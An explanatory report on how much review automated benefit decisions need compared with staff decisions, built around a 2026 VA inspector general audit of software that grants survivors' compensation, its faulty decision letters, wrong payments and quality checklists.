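# How Much Review Automated Benefit Decisions Need Compared with Human Ones

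## How benefit claims are decided and checked

A benefit claim is a request for a payment that the law promises to people who meet certain conditions. The agency that receives it must establish the facts, apply the law, pay the right amount and tell the claimant what it decided and why. Officials traditionally did all of this, and because they make mistakes, agencies added checks such as a second signature before payment and audits of finished cases. Software now does part of the work in many programs and all of it in some. Agencies and their auditors disagree about how much checking a decision needs when no official made it.

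That disagreement has practical consequences at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which decides claims, paid over $195 billion in compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to VA figures cited in 2026 by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The VA completed a record 3 million claims that year, the news site MeriTalk reported. No agency can fully re-examine that many decisions, so most later checks use samples.

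### A survivor's claim, decided by staff

Suppose a veteran dies of a heart condition that the VA had already traced to military service, and the veteran's widow applies for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly tax-free payment to survivors in such cases. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), a report by the VA's independent Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), describes how the VA handles a claim like hers.

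In what the VA calls traditional processing, the claim goes to the Philadelphia Pension Management Center, where a claims processor reads the application and gathers evidence. For this widow, the evidence would include the death certificate, proof of the marriage and the veteran's medical records. A different processor weighs the evidence and writes the rating decision, which grants or refuses the benefit and gives the reasons. A veterans service representative then prepares a letter to the widow and the award, the entry that will generate the payments. VA procedure bars that representative from approving the award, so another representative has to authorize it before the money and the letter go out.

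Federal law requires the VA to tell the widow in its decision letter which issues it decided, what evidence and law it considered, how she can obtain that evidence, and which findings of fact were in her favor. A favorable finding, such as that the death was service-connected or that she was the veteran's spouse, binds later VA decision-makers unless it is clearly wrong. If she later disputes the start date of her payments, she should not have to prove the marriage again.

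### The same claim, decided by software

In May 2020 the VA began phasing in a second route. Software now screens the widow's application to check whether its rules cover the claim. If they do, it scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, extracts their data and applies predetermined rules to it. If the claim satisfies every rule, the software generates the rating decision, authorizes the payment and produces the letter. The whole sequence can run without an official looking at the claim.

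The software only grants claims. A claim that fails a rule at any stage goes to the staff in Philadelphia, so a person still makes every decision to refuse.

People exercise judgment on the automated route too, but in advance. Staff of the Pension and Fiduciary Service, the VBA office in charge of survivors' benefits, wrote the rules, and the VA's Office of Information and Technology turned them into code. Two widows whose documents yield the same data get the same answer. This removes differences between officials, but a rule defect, a fault in the rules or the programming, repeats in every claim it touches. For example, a tired official might accept an unrelated cause of death once, while a rule that accepts it will keep doing so until someone rewrites it.

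### Three kinds of system

The survivors' system is an old and fairly simple type of software that applies fixed rules written by people. Its results are predictable once the data are entered, but reading scanned documents is a separate step with its own errors. When such a system decides a claim and the result takes effect without an official approving it first, the decision is automated.

Decision support tools leave the decision to an official. Bracci, a director at the VA inspector general's office, described one for high blood pressure claims in testimony to a House subcommittee (*Statement of Stephen Bracci*, 2024). It compiles blood pressure readings and medication data from VA treatment records into a summary sheet, which the official uses as evidence. The official can still make a mistake by trusting the sheet. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023)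 found that the tool missed relevant information, picked up false evidence and did not search all of the VA's health record systems, so officials still had to review the records by hand. VA employees told Hogan that an automated claims-review tool makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to denials (*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, 2026).

Robert Orifici, the VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, with software assisting, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. His statement did not cover survivors' claims, some of which software grants on its own.

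Systems built on language models work differently from either example. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, without anyone writing its rules one by one. It can summarize a file that no rule-writer foresaw. But it may also answer the same question differently when the wording changes, and a reviewer who finds a mistake cannot trace it to a faulty rule. Such a model could support an official or, in principle, decide alone, so the technology does not determine who makes the decision. At the VA, the acting chief AI officer has presented general-purpose AI tools as a way to reduce paperwork and manual internal processes. MeriTalk's *VA Plans New AI Tools to Cut Administrative Burden* cites an agency study in which employees who used them saved about six hours a week. The officer did not describe using the tools to decide claims.

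The label "AI" doesn't help much in telling these systems apart. The VA's inventory lists 367 AI systems, ranging from clinical tools to systems that help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*).

### Four points at which errors can be caught

Before launching a system, an agency can check it for errors by running old or invented claims through the software and comparing the results with the correct ones. Finding a defect in the rules costs the least at this stage because the agency has not yet paid anyone based on the system's decisions. But testing reveals only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and it relies on the testers knowing the right answer. If they misread the law in the same way as the people who wrote the rules, they will miss the error.

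The survivors' system had a related problem. In April 2020, the month before the phase-in began, a VBA analyst reported that automated rating decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The Pension and Fiduciary Service closed the report that month without acting on it. VA OIG concluded from the tracking records that the office thought it was enough to list the death certificate in the decision and the application in the letter. Staff have no real equivalent of a pre-launch test, and the closest thing is training.

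On the traditional route, an official must next approve each award before it is paid. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) sets out this official's duties for disability claims, which also go through award and authorization. The official must verify, among other things, that the right person signed the application, that the decision covers every benefit the veteran claimed and that the date of the claim is correct, and must review the award and the letter for accuracy. The official does not redo the medical judgment, and VBA told the auditors that these employees have no training in disability evaluation. Because they see one file at a time, they are also unlikely to notice when the same odd result appears in hundreds of files. They may also fail to review claims properly, as the auditors found of one employee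 who had authorized about 85,300 claims in three years. The automated route for survivors has no such step, because the software authorizes its own awards.

Quality review takes a sample of finished decisions and compares each one with a checklist. Unlike a single file, a sample can reveal a pattern and yield an error rate, but the payments have usually gone out by then. Claimants outside the sample benefit only if the agency also traces the fault to their cases, and reviewers are unlikely to record a fault that the checklist omits. An agency can instead review decisions before they take effect. At the Social Security Administration, an automated process selects sample cases when officials enter their determinations and sends them to reviewers before the determinations take effect, according to the agency's staff instructions (SSA, 2026).

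An appeal gives the claimant a new decision, but the claimant has to request it. Widows who receive too little may appeal if they can tell from the letter that something is missing. They have no reason to appeal if they receive too much, or if the amount is right but the letter omits findings in their favor. Because the survivors' software issues only grants, appeals are a poor source of information about its errors.

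### What quality review is for

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, first recommended quality assurance for benefit claims in 1973. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) renewed and extended that advice. It defines a quality assurance system as an agency's internal means of finding and fixing problems, in individual cases and across a program. Unlike an appeal, such a system is not mainly meant to correct individual decisions. ACUS also warns agencies not to judge quality from appeals alone, because appealed cases may not be representative.

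Under the ACUS standard, reviewers should assess whether officials found the facts accurately and applied the law correctly, whether decisions comply with all applicable requirements, and whether they are fair, timely and consistent with others of the same type. ACUS also asks agencies to consider reviewing the reasoning behind decisions as well as whether they would likely be upheld on appeal. A grant for the right amount can therefore fail to meet the standard if the agency left out an explanation that the law requires.

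On the choice of cases, ACUS describes four methods and finds a weakness in each:

- Review of every case suits small programs and is impractical for large ones.
- Random sampling copes with volume but may use up reviewers' time on cases with nothing wrong.
- Stratified sampling deliberately takes more cases of a chosen type, which helps with known problems and may systematically miss others.
- Targeted selection goes straight to cases with particular features, and so may overlook problems that nobody suspected.

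ACUS therefore suggests combining methods. It also wants reviewers to be free of pressure from the people whose work they examine, and it wants agencies to report recurring problems to those who write the rules. Such reporting matters a good deal for software because a new rule can fix a defect in all future claims at once. However, ACUS wrote with human decision-makers in mind. Its recommendation treats software as an aid to officials and reviewers and does not address decisions that software makes alone.

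### Checklists and samples at the VA

A quality review checklist is a set of questions that the reviewer answers for each sampled case, usually with yes, no or not applicable. Each question has a list of specific faults under it. The checklist for veterans service representatives, which VA OIG reprinted in 2025, has twelve questions. One asks whether the VA properly notified the claimant, and its faults include a letter that leaves out appeal rights or a summary of the evidence. The last question covers defects that need correcting but do not count as critical. For example, a pension letter that omits favorable findings is classed there as a "correctable comment". The checklist therefore determines both which faults reviewers look for and how much each one counts.

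VBA samples the work of its staff in two ways. The inspector general has examined both most closely for disability claims. The national program, the Systematic Technical Accuracy Review (STAR), dates from 1998. Each month a central office randomly samples the claims that staff completed the month before, and an analyst reviews each claim from evidence gathering to authorization. The checklist for rating decisions had 16 elements and 166 categories, according to VA OIG's *The STAR Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected Claims-Processing Deficiencies* (2020). Analysts sort what they find into benefit-entitlement errors, which affect or could affect the outcome, and procedural deficiencies, which do not. In 2020 senior reviewers rechecked only the benefit-entitlement errors.

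The same division applies to the accuracy rates the VA publishes. VBA calculates one rate by claim and another by issue, and only benefit-entitlement errors lower either rate. If a claim raises ten issues and staff get one wrong, the claim scores 0 percent by the first method and 90 percent by the second. MeriTalk reported in 2026 that the VA put its accuracy over twelve months at 94.02 percent. If the VA still calculates accuracy as VA OIG described, purely procedural faults do not lower that figure.

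The other program checks individual employees. For veterans service representatives, reviewers generally examine three randomly chosen cases a month and look only at what that employee did. VA OIG's *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (2020) explains that a central office has chosen the cases since 2017 and that, since 2018, reviewers have no longer assessed colleagues in their own office. Every error counts as critical, whether or not it changes the outcome. The auditors estimated that reviewers missed errors they should have identified in about 35 percent of the reviews of rating staff from July to September 2018. Since then, Bracci told Congress, VBA has satisfied the inspector general on all five of the audit's recommendations.

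No employee makes an automated decision, so a reviewer can't pull three of that employee's cases. The Pension and Fiduciary Service instead reviews the survivors' system after each enhancement, carries out targeted reviews when it identifies a trend, and runs an automation quality program with a separate checklist. For claims decided by staff, its reviewers check whether the summary of evidence is complete, whether staff developed the claim properly and whether the overall decision is appropriate. For automated claims, they mostly check whether the software extracted data incorrectly, failed to follow its own requirements or made a wrong decision because of a defect. Which checks would apply to the widow's claim depends on whether staff or software decided it. VA OIG judged in 2026 that the checks for automated claims were less rigorous.

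## What the inspector general found in automated survivors' claims

The VA inspector general reached that judgment while auditing the decisions themselves. The audit ran from October 2024 to January 2026 and was published on April 30, 2026. The auditors concluded that the available evidence supported most of the software's grants, but that in nearly every case the decision or the letter had a legal or procedural fault. They estimated that at least 2 percent of the grants led to a wrong payment.

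### How the auditors chose the cases

The auditors began with 8,488 claims for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation that the software granted from September 1, 2023, through August 31, 2024. Some were outside the review's scope, so the auditors estimated the relevant population at 8,119. They left out grants for deaths that resulted from VA medical treatment and grants based on the veteran's total disability at the time of death, although VBA has fully automated the total-disability grants since 2014.

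Preliminary tests had suggested that the software was more likely to make an error when hypertension (high blood pressure) was among the causes of death. The auditors therefore divided the claims into 1,003 that involved hypertension and 7,485 that did not, and drew a random sample of 80 from each group. This gave them enough hypertension claims to study, but such claims then made up half of the sample and only about 12 percent of the population. The auditors' statistician corrected for this by weighting the claims, so that each sampled hypertension claim counts for about 12 claims in the final estimates and each of the others counts for about 90.

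For each claim, the team compared the decision and the letter with the law and the VA's procedures manual. VBA officials told the team that automated claims have to follow the same rules as claims that staff decide. The team later checked 20 more automated decisions from September and October 2025, a year after the main review period, and found similar errors. It did not publish how many of these had errors, so it is unclear whether errors had become less common.

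The auditors did not draw a matching sample of claims that staff had granted. Their results therefore show how well the software followed the rules, but not how it compared with staff in the Philadelphia office, who may well have made some of the same mistakes.

### Faults in the decisions and letters

Five faults in the paperwork turned up in most of the sampled cases. Wrong payments were much rarer.

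| Fault | Cases among the 160 sampled | Estimate for all 8,119 grants | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision does not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 | 7,969 or more |
| Decision lacks the long-form narrative | 159 | 8,107 | 7,881 to 8,117 |
| Letter does not list the evidence properly | 145 | 7,166 | 7,020 or more |
| Letter omits favorable findings | 145 | 7,166 | 7,020 or more |
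| Code sheet has its entries in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | 5,654 to 7,332 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 | 124 to 713 |

If the auditors drew many samples in the same way, about 90 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true number. VA OIG mostly reported the lower limits, so it gives "at least 8,000" decisions and "at least 7,000" letters.

The evidence lists failed most often. Federal law requires the VA to summarize the evidence it considered, and the manual also requires the summary to identify each form or type of evidence and the date the VA received it. None of the 160 sampled decisions met the requirement. Most listed only the death certificate. They often left out the evidence the software had used to verify that the claimant was the surviving spouse.

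The letters usually named more documents than the decisions did, but in vague terms such as "The application" or "Proof of the Veteran's death," with no form number or date. The date can matter even to a widow whose claim succeeded, because if she thinks her payments started too late, she will want to know when the VA recorded receiving her application.

Some of these faults are more serious than others. A decision that leaves out the proof of marriage breaks the law, while one that lists the proof without its date of receipt breaks only the manual's rules. VA OIG gave the same estimate, at least 8,000, for legal and for procedural faults, and reported a single count for evidence lists in decisions, so readers cannot tell how many of the 160 decisions had only the lesser fault.

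Omitting favorable findings is a legal error. The automated letters had a "Findings of Facts" section, but it typically referred the survivor to a generic attachment listing the legal criteria for the benefit. A widow could learn from it that the law requires a service-connected death and an eligible spouse, but not that the VA had found both in her case. If an official later questioned her marriage, she might have trouble showing that the VA had already accepted it.

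Staff of the Pension and Fiduciary Service agreed with this finding in May 2025, but VBA's formal response of March 2026 maintained that the automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements," because the law sets no minimum number of favorable findings and lets the agency put them in either the decision or the letter. That defense would be reasonable for a letter that listed only some of the findings, but it is weak for one that listed none, unless the accompanying decision included them, and VBA did not claim that it did.

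The manual required a long-form narrative that explained the grant thoroughly, discussed the relevant evidence and gave reasons why that evidence was or was not persuasive. Only one of the 160 decisions complied. On this point the auditors did hear about the traditional route, from staff who said that officials in the field often wrote short narratives too. In March 2025, the month the auditors first presented their findings, the VA removed the requirement for all survivors' decisions, so a decision with the same short narrative might pass today.

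VA OIG accepted that short narratives are often good enough. It was still concerned that officials must add an explanation when a decision needs one, such as when the evidence on each side was equally persuasive and the claimant got the benefit of the doubt. The software cannot recognize such a case. It is hard to say how often this matters, since the claim would probably fail one of the software's fixed rules and go to staff anyway.

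The code sheets matter least to survivors. A code sheet is an internal summary of the veteran's service, disabilities and benefits, which staff may consult in later claims and quality reviews. Most of the automated sheets listed their entries in the wrong order. The auditors found the manual unclear about whether these sheets should include information on disabilities when the decision concerns a death.

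### How nine wrong payments became $2.7 million

Nine of the 160 sampled grants led to a wrong payment. According to VA OIG, these errors occurred because the software granted benefits for a death from a condition unrelated to military service, failed to verify the claimant's eligibility, started payments from the wrong date, or did not pay a surviving spouse the extra amount due for a caregiver's help.

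The auditors did not publish how the nine cases were divided between their two samples, but only a split of five hypertension claims and four others fits their total. After weighting, the five represent about 60 grants and the four about 360, which together give the published estimate of 418 wrong payments, or about 5 percent of all the grants.

The estimate of 418 is imprecise because it depends heavily on four cases. One more faulty claim among the 80 that did not involve hypertension would have raised it by about 90. The interval runs from 124 to 713, or 1.5 to 8.8 percent of the grants. VA OIG considered the estimate too variable to put in the body of its report and gave a lower limit instead.

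The inspector general based the words "at least 2 percent" on a lower limit of 189, which is 2.3 percent of 8,119, although the interval begins at 124. A two-sided 90 percent interval leaves a 5 percent risk that the true number lies below the range and a 5 percent risk that it lies above. Auditors who want to state only a minimum can ignore the upper end and accept a 10 percent risk that the true number is below their limit, which here raises the limit from 124 to 189.

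The report's figure of $2.7 million in improper payments is also a cautious minimum. The statistician's best estimate was $6.7 million, with an interval from $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The report used the one-sided lower limit of $2,727,764, about 40 percent of the best estimate. The figure combines underpayments and overpayments, and VA OIG did not publish the share of each.

### A grant based on the wrong disease

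Michael Lostritto, a lawyer who represents veterans, describes one of the wrong payments in *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits* (2026). A veteran died in 2023 of acute respiratory failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Congestive heart failure and pulmonary hypertension contributed. None of these four conditions was service-connected, but the veteran also had ordinary hypertension, which the VA had accepted was caused by military service.

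The software mistook pulmonary hypertension, one of the veteran's causes of death, for the service-connected hypertension in the veteran's record, so it treated the death as service-connected and granted the claim. These are different conditions. Ordinary hypertension is high pressure in the arteries that supply the whole body, while pulmonary hypertension affects the arteries of the lungs. Lostritto does not explain how the programming went wrong, but a rule that looked for the word "hypertension" and ignored the word "pulmonary" would produce this result.

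*A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the software approved the claim in only two days and that the survivor received $22,692. The benefit is paid monthly, and Lostritto puts the total at more than $22,000 as of December 2024. Nieberg attributes the death to heart disease, but in Lostritto's fuller account heart disease was only a contributing condition.

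The payments were improper because the VA had no evidence connecting the death to military service, though a connection could still have existed. VA OIG noted that linking hypertension with pulmonary hypertension would require a medical opinion. In traditional processing, the official who weighs the evidence can request one, but the automated claim bypassed both that official and the one who authorizes payment. If a software rule caused the error, it would recur with any similar death certificate, but VA OIG did not report how many other grants involved this mix-up.

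### What the figure of 98 percent refers to

Some press coverage greatly overstated the harm the audit found. WHQR, a public radio station in North Carolina, ran the headline *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). That percentage compares the 8,000 faulty decisions or letters with the 8,100 grants. The survivor received the benefit in all of these cases, and the evidence supported the grant in most of them. Of the 160 sampled grants, 151 involved no wrong payment. Even at the upper end of the auditors' interval for wrong payments, more than 90 percent of the grants would have led to correct payments.

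WHQR also reported that 98 percent of the award letters omitted favorable findings or failed to summarize the evidence properly. The auditors estimated that each of those faults appeared in about 88 percent of the letters. The 98 percent figure applies only to decisions and letters taken together. Both WHQR and Nieberg described the $2.7 million as overpayments, although it includes money that survivors should have received but did not.

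Only an official can refuse a survivor's claim, though automated rules that are too strict could make the survivor wait longer. An attorney nevertheless told WHQR that the automated system might be rejecting valid claims, and Lostritto attributes a similar warning to the inspector general, while noting that the auditors documented no examples. Their sample contained only grants, so it could not have included a wrongly rejected claim.

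### What the two checklists covered

The Pension and Fiduciary Service reviewed samples of automated decisions throughout this period, but its reviewers missed most of the faults in the paperwork because their checklist did not include them. The table compares that checklist with the one for staff decisions, as VA OIG described them.

| Point to check | Checklist for staff decisions | Checklist for automated decisions |
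|---|---|---|
| Correct extraction of data by the software | Does not apply | Yes |
| Compliance of the software with its own requirements | Does not apply | Yes |
| Correctness of the decision to grant | Yes | Yes |
| Proper development and research of the claim | Yes | No |
| Complete summary of the evidence | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the decision | Yes | No |
| Legally required content of the letter, such as favorable findings | Yes | Not all of it; no check of favorable findings |
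| Type, form number and date of receipt of each item of evidence | Not specified | No |
| Format of the code sheet | Not specified | No |

VBA had designed the automation checklist to examine outcomes. Reviewers looked for workflow problems that could lead to an unintended decision, and they checked whether the grant was right. If the pulmonary hypertension claim was in the sample, a reviewer who compared the death certificate with the veteran's record should have marked the grant as wrong. The checklist did not cover missing favorable findings, so reviewing more claims would not have caught them. The auditors found the kind of error that the checklist covered in 9 of 160 cases, and they found faults that it did not cover in 134 or more.

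The second item in the table also has a limitation. If the software's requirements never included a list of favorable findings, a letter without one complies with them, and a reviewer who compares the letter with the requirements will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to compare the letter with the law to notice the fault.

During the twelve months that the auditors examined, neither the service's post-enhancement reviews nor its targeted reviews led to a recommendation for improving the automation.

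In an earlier audit of the same office's software for burial benefits, the reviewers did notice a fault in the letters. That audit, VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025), estimated that 83 percent of 12,500 automated claims contained an error and that 16 percent led to underpayments, worth about $1.9 million. These were claims from eligible people whose files contained a funeral bill, so the rates do not apply to burial claims in general. The software handled about 90 percent of burial allowances and 95 percent of plot allowances correctly. Most errors concerned the cost of transporting the veteran's remains.

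The software could not read an itemized funeral bill and was supposed to send claims for transportation to staff. When a law widened eligibility in January 2023, the software had no rule for sending the newly eligible claims to staff, and it denied some of them itself. The quality team was reviewing automated claims every month, but it first recorded this problem in its report for March 2023, once the VA's lawyers had pointed out the full effect of the new law earlier that month. That report covered 45 claims and found errors in nine. VBA changed the rules in August, and staff went back over about 5,600 claims that the defect might have affected.

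Many burial letters contained no decision on transportation costs, even though the VA has to tell claimants what it decided. The quality team reported this in October 2022 and again in October 2023, but as of December 2024 the VA had still not corrected the software. Several VBA offices compete for the time of the same programmers, who plan their work quarter by quarter. VA OIG closed its recommendation on the burial software in September 2025. A better checklist would have helped the survivors' program find its faulty letters, but someone must also have the time and authority to act on what reviewers find.

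### VBA's objection to the sampling

In its comments on the draft of the 2026 audit, VBA raised "significant concerns" about the separate sample of hypertension claims. It said the auditors had not explained how they determined that such claims were more prone to error, or how the two groups compared. VA OIG replied that it had not reached that conclusion. Its early tests had suggested a higher risk, so it drew the extra hypertension claims to examine that possibility. It added that it had shown the method to VBA's chief of quality sampling at the start, that VBA had not objected until its formal comments, and that VBA's own quality staff agreed with the errors the auditors found.

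The reply is convincing on the main results. Taking extra cases from one group does not distort an estimate if the statistician weights them correctly, and in this audit the weights made little difference. Without them, the estimate from nine wrong payments in 160 cases would have been about 457 in the whole population, compared with the published 418. The sampling could hardly have affected the finding on evidence lists, since all 160 decisions had the fault.

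VBA reasonably objected that the auditors did not publish results for each group, which it said could help it improve the rules for hypertension. But those results would probably have shown little. The weights imply five wrong payments among 80 hypertension claims and four among 80 others, and a difference of one case is no evidence that hypertension claims are riskier.

VBA disputed the statistics again in October 2026, this time over an audit of decisions made by its staff. According to Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026), the auditors estimated that staff had made at least one error in 17,900 of 47,300 decisions on painful scars, or about 38 percent. They attributed about $5.6 million in overpayments to 920 of those decisions. VBA answered that the auditors had examined only 130 decisions and that seven of the errors had led to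 improper payments. It put those seven at 5.4 percent of the sample and "about 0.015 percent" of all the decisions.

The second percentage is misleading because VBA divided the seven errors in the sample by all 47,300 decisions, as if the auditors had checked every decision and found no other errors. The 5.4 percent figure is more informative. It is close to the best estimate of 5 percent for the survivors' software, but the two benefits differ too much for the comparison to show whether staff or software pays more accurately. In both the audit of staff decisions and the audit of automated ones, faults that did not affect payment greatly outnumbered wrong payments.

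### Where the recommendations stand

VA OIG made three recommendations in the survivors' audit. The first was that VBA bring the automated decisions and letters fully into line with the law and the manual. The second was that it revise the automation checklist so that automated decisions get the same scrutiny as staff decisions. The third was that it ask the VA's lawyers whether a modernization plan the department had sent to Congress complied with a 2022 law. VBA agreed with the first in part and with the third in principle. It accepted the second but rejected any suggestion that the automation checklist must be identical to the one for staff, which it said exists to detect human variance.

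In mid-October 2026, the inspector general's online list, *All Reports*, showed the second recommendation as closed and implemented and the first as still open. VBA's plan for the first depends on a new system, Smart Pension Automation, which was due to replace the existing platform in April 2026. Corrections planned for after the launch would improve the narratives and code sheets, add the dates the VA received the evidence, and update the favorable findings in the letters. VBA aimed to finish them by October 31, 2026. On the third recommendation, VBA told VA OIG in March that it had consulted the lawyers again and was considering its next steps, with a target date of June 30.

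A VA spokesperson told Nieberg in May that the department was on track to carry out the recommendations later in the year. Neither that statement nor the inspector general's October list covers whether the new platform had launched. The list also predates VBA's deadline, so the corrections may have been made since. If they have not, and if the revised checklist now includes favorable findings, reviewers will repeatedly record the same known fault in the letters.

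None of the recommendations explicitly requires VBA to send corrected letters to the roughly 7,000 survivors whose letters lacked favorable findings, or to search the rest of the 8,119 grants for wrong payments.

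## What giving automated claims the same scrutiny means

VBA and the inspector general agree that automated decisions need proper review, and neither wants identical checklists for software and staff. VBA wrote that its automation checklist "will never mirror" the ones for staff claims, because those are there to detect human variance, meaning differences in how officials, or the same official on different days, decide similar cases. The inspector general replied that it had not asked for identical lists. It wanted a checklist good enough to identify decisions and letters that did not comply with the law or the manual.

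VBA's reply did not settle what the recommendation's phrase "the same scrutiny" requires. VBA promised a revised checklist with "consistent quality benchmarks" by the end of April 2026, and the VA Office of Inspector General closed the recommendation on July 8. The office presumably found the new list adequate for survivors' claims, but any agency that automates its decisions has to work out what the phrase means for its own program.

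The inspector general's method allows different checklists for staff and automated decisions. The auditors assessed VBA against a principle in GAO's standards for internal control that managers should design checks to achieve their objectives and respond to risks. Staff and software create different risks. For example, asking whether a program extracted a date correctly from a scanned form would achieve nothing in a review of staff decisions.

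### Four meanings of equal scrutiny

An agency that promises equal scrutiny could mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What the agency would have to show |
|---|---|
| Same steps | Officials carry out the same checks on both routes |
| Same legal standard | Reviewers measure both kinds of decision against the same law and manual |
| Same chance of catching an error | A faulty decision is as likely to come to light on one route as on the other |
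| Same harm left uncaught | The faults that nobody catches do no more damage on one route than on the other |

VBA rejected the first meaning, and VA OIG never asked for it. They agree in principle on the second, since VBA accepts that the same rules apply to both routes, but those rules have little effect if nobody checks that they are followed.

The last two meanings, equal harm and an equal chance of detection, can call for opposite changes to review. Suppose staff and software each decide 10,000 claims a year. Staff underpay 400 people by $1,000 each, and checks catch half of those errors, which leaves $200,000 unpaid. Software underpays 100 people by $1,000 each, and checks catch a quarter of those errors, which leaves $75,000 unpaid. The software's errors are half as likely to be caught, but claimants lose less money to them overall. An agency that aims for equal harm could review the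 software even less, while one that aims for an equal chance of detection would have to double the share of software errors it catches.

Equal harm is attractive because it sends reviewers where they can do the most good, but it is hard to apply. The agency must know how many errors its checks miss, which it cannot learn from the checks themselves. VBA's automation reviewers were not asked about favorable findings, so their results would have suggested that no letters lacked them, when at least 7,000 did. The agency must also put a value on faults that cost nobody money today. Even if the software underpays fewer people than staff do, that does not help a widow whose underpayment goes unnoticed.

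An equal chance of detection treats individual claimants more fairly, but it can be a low target if the checks on staff are poor. The law gives a firmer benchmark than current practice does. The American Legion Department of California's *One third of veteran disability reduction cases had errors* describes another VA OIG report, on cases in which VBA proposed or completed a cut in disability compensation. Claims processors made at least one error in about 34 percent of these cases, and the errors included incomplete notices to veterans. If reviewers of staff decisions overlook such notices, reviewing automated decisions only as well would leave survivors with bad letters whether their claims were decided by staff or by automation.

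### What the notice is for

The clearest test of equal scrutiny is a correct payment whose letter omits favorable findings. The U.S. Code's *Decisions and notices of decisions* (title 38, section 5104) lists seven things that a notice must contain. Five of them, including the evidence summary and the favorable findings, apply to every decision. The conditions that the claimant failed to meet are required only for denials, and the criteria for a higher level of compensation are required only where relevant.

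Before Congress rewrote the list in 2017 as part of a reform of veterans' appeals, the VA had to give reasons and summarize the evidence only when it denied a benefit. The new rules took effect in February 2019. *VA Claims and Appeals Modernization* (2019), the Department of Veterans Affairs regulation that implemented the reform, states that the seven items apply whether or not the VA denies the claim. A checklist that covered only whether a grant was correct would have suited the old law fairly well.

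The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA Claims and Appeals Modernization* (2018), the proposal for the same regulation, explained that the fuller notices are meant to help claimants choose how to challenge a decision. A claimant who disagrees with a decision has one year to ask a more senior official to decide again on the same evidence, file a supplemental claim with new and relevant evidence, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

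Suppose a widow's payments start three months later than she expected. If the VA had her application on the earlier date and overlooked it, a senior official can correct the mistake from the existing file. If the application never arrived, she needs to find proof that she sent it. She can tell which problem she has from a letter that lists the application with its date of receipt, but not from one that lists only "The application." She may try another route if the first fails, but she cannot pursue two at once on the same issue, so a wrong choice delays her.

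Under *Procedural due process and other rights* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the file closes to new evidence when the VA issues notice of its decision. Anything the widow sends afterward normally counts only if she files a new or supplemental claim. Software can reach that point quickly, and in the pulmonary hypertension case it took two days. That speed is welcome when the decision is right, but it leaves little time to send a missing document. The summary of evidence is then the easiest way for a survivor to find out what the VA considered.

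Favorable findings protect a claimant later because officials cannot easily overturn them. Congress required "clear and convincing evidence" to overturn one. The Department of Veterans Affairs chose a stricter test in its 2019 regulation, partly so that claimants would less often feel the department was working against them. An official may now set a finding aside only for a clear and unmistakable error, for example when nothing in the file plausibly supports it.

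The regulation does not fit software well because it defines a finding as a conclusion "made by an adjudicator," according to FindLaw's *Binding nature of decisions*. The VA adopted that wording before software began to decide claims like the widow's. A later official would probably accept that a fact established by the VA's own software counts as a VA finding. But if the letter does not state the fact, the survivor may have to argue both that the software reached a conclusion and what it was.

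A faulty notice can also affect whether a decision becomes final. A decision binds VA offices as soon as the department issues it, but it becomes final only when the claimant can no longer seek review. After that, she generally has to show an undebatable error that changed the outcome, which is much harder. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability attorney, told WHQR that a denial without the legally required contents never becomes final, so the claim remains pending and the claimant may keep the original date for back payments. Hillan Sosa was discussing denials, which the survivors' software doesn't issue, but a survivor whose grant omitted the extra amount for a caregiver could try a similar argument. If it succeeded, the VA would have to reopen decisions it had considered settled for years.

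Survivors whom the VA paid by mistake also need a clear notice. Favorable findings do not guarantee that their payments will continue, because the VA kept its separate rules for ending an award. In most cases, the VA must give survivors 60 days to submit evidence before it reduces or stops payments. They can use that time better if they know which disease the VA thought had caused the death.

### Whether a correct payment is enough

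VBA maintains that its automated decisions were lawful. Besides its points about the number and location of favorable findings, it argued that such findings include only facts crucial to entitlement. It also said it had tried to balance the expanded legal requirements with procedures that suited claimants and its own offices. VBA is right about location, since the regulation lets the VA spread the required contents across the letter and its enclosures.

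Congress limited one item on its list to denials but did not limit favorable findings that way, so it evidently wanted them in grants too. VBA could also have argued that a grant implies the findings, because a survivor who receives the benefit and an enclosure listing its legal conditions can infer that she met them all. That is a reasonable way to read the letter, but it is hard to reconcile with the law, which lists the summary of the applicable law separately from the favorable findings. The enclosure supplies only the summary.

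A survivor who learns only that she won may also be unable to infer why. A death may qualify because a service-connected disability caused it, or because the law presumes a link between the disease and military service. If the letter in the pulmonary hypertension case had named the disease that the software relied on, anyone comparing the letter with the death certificate could have seen the mistake.

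The practical argument for concentrating on payments is better than the legal one. Most survivors care far more about the money than about the list of evidence, and few will ever need a favorable finding. Reviewing the wording of letters also takes time away from looking for underpayments. VBA emphasizes outcomes when judging faults in staff decisions too, not only automated ones. In its response to the audit of painful scars, which Military Times reported in October 2026, it stressed that 53 of the 60 errors were "technical or procedural issues" that had not led to wrong payments.

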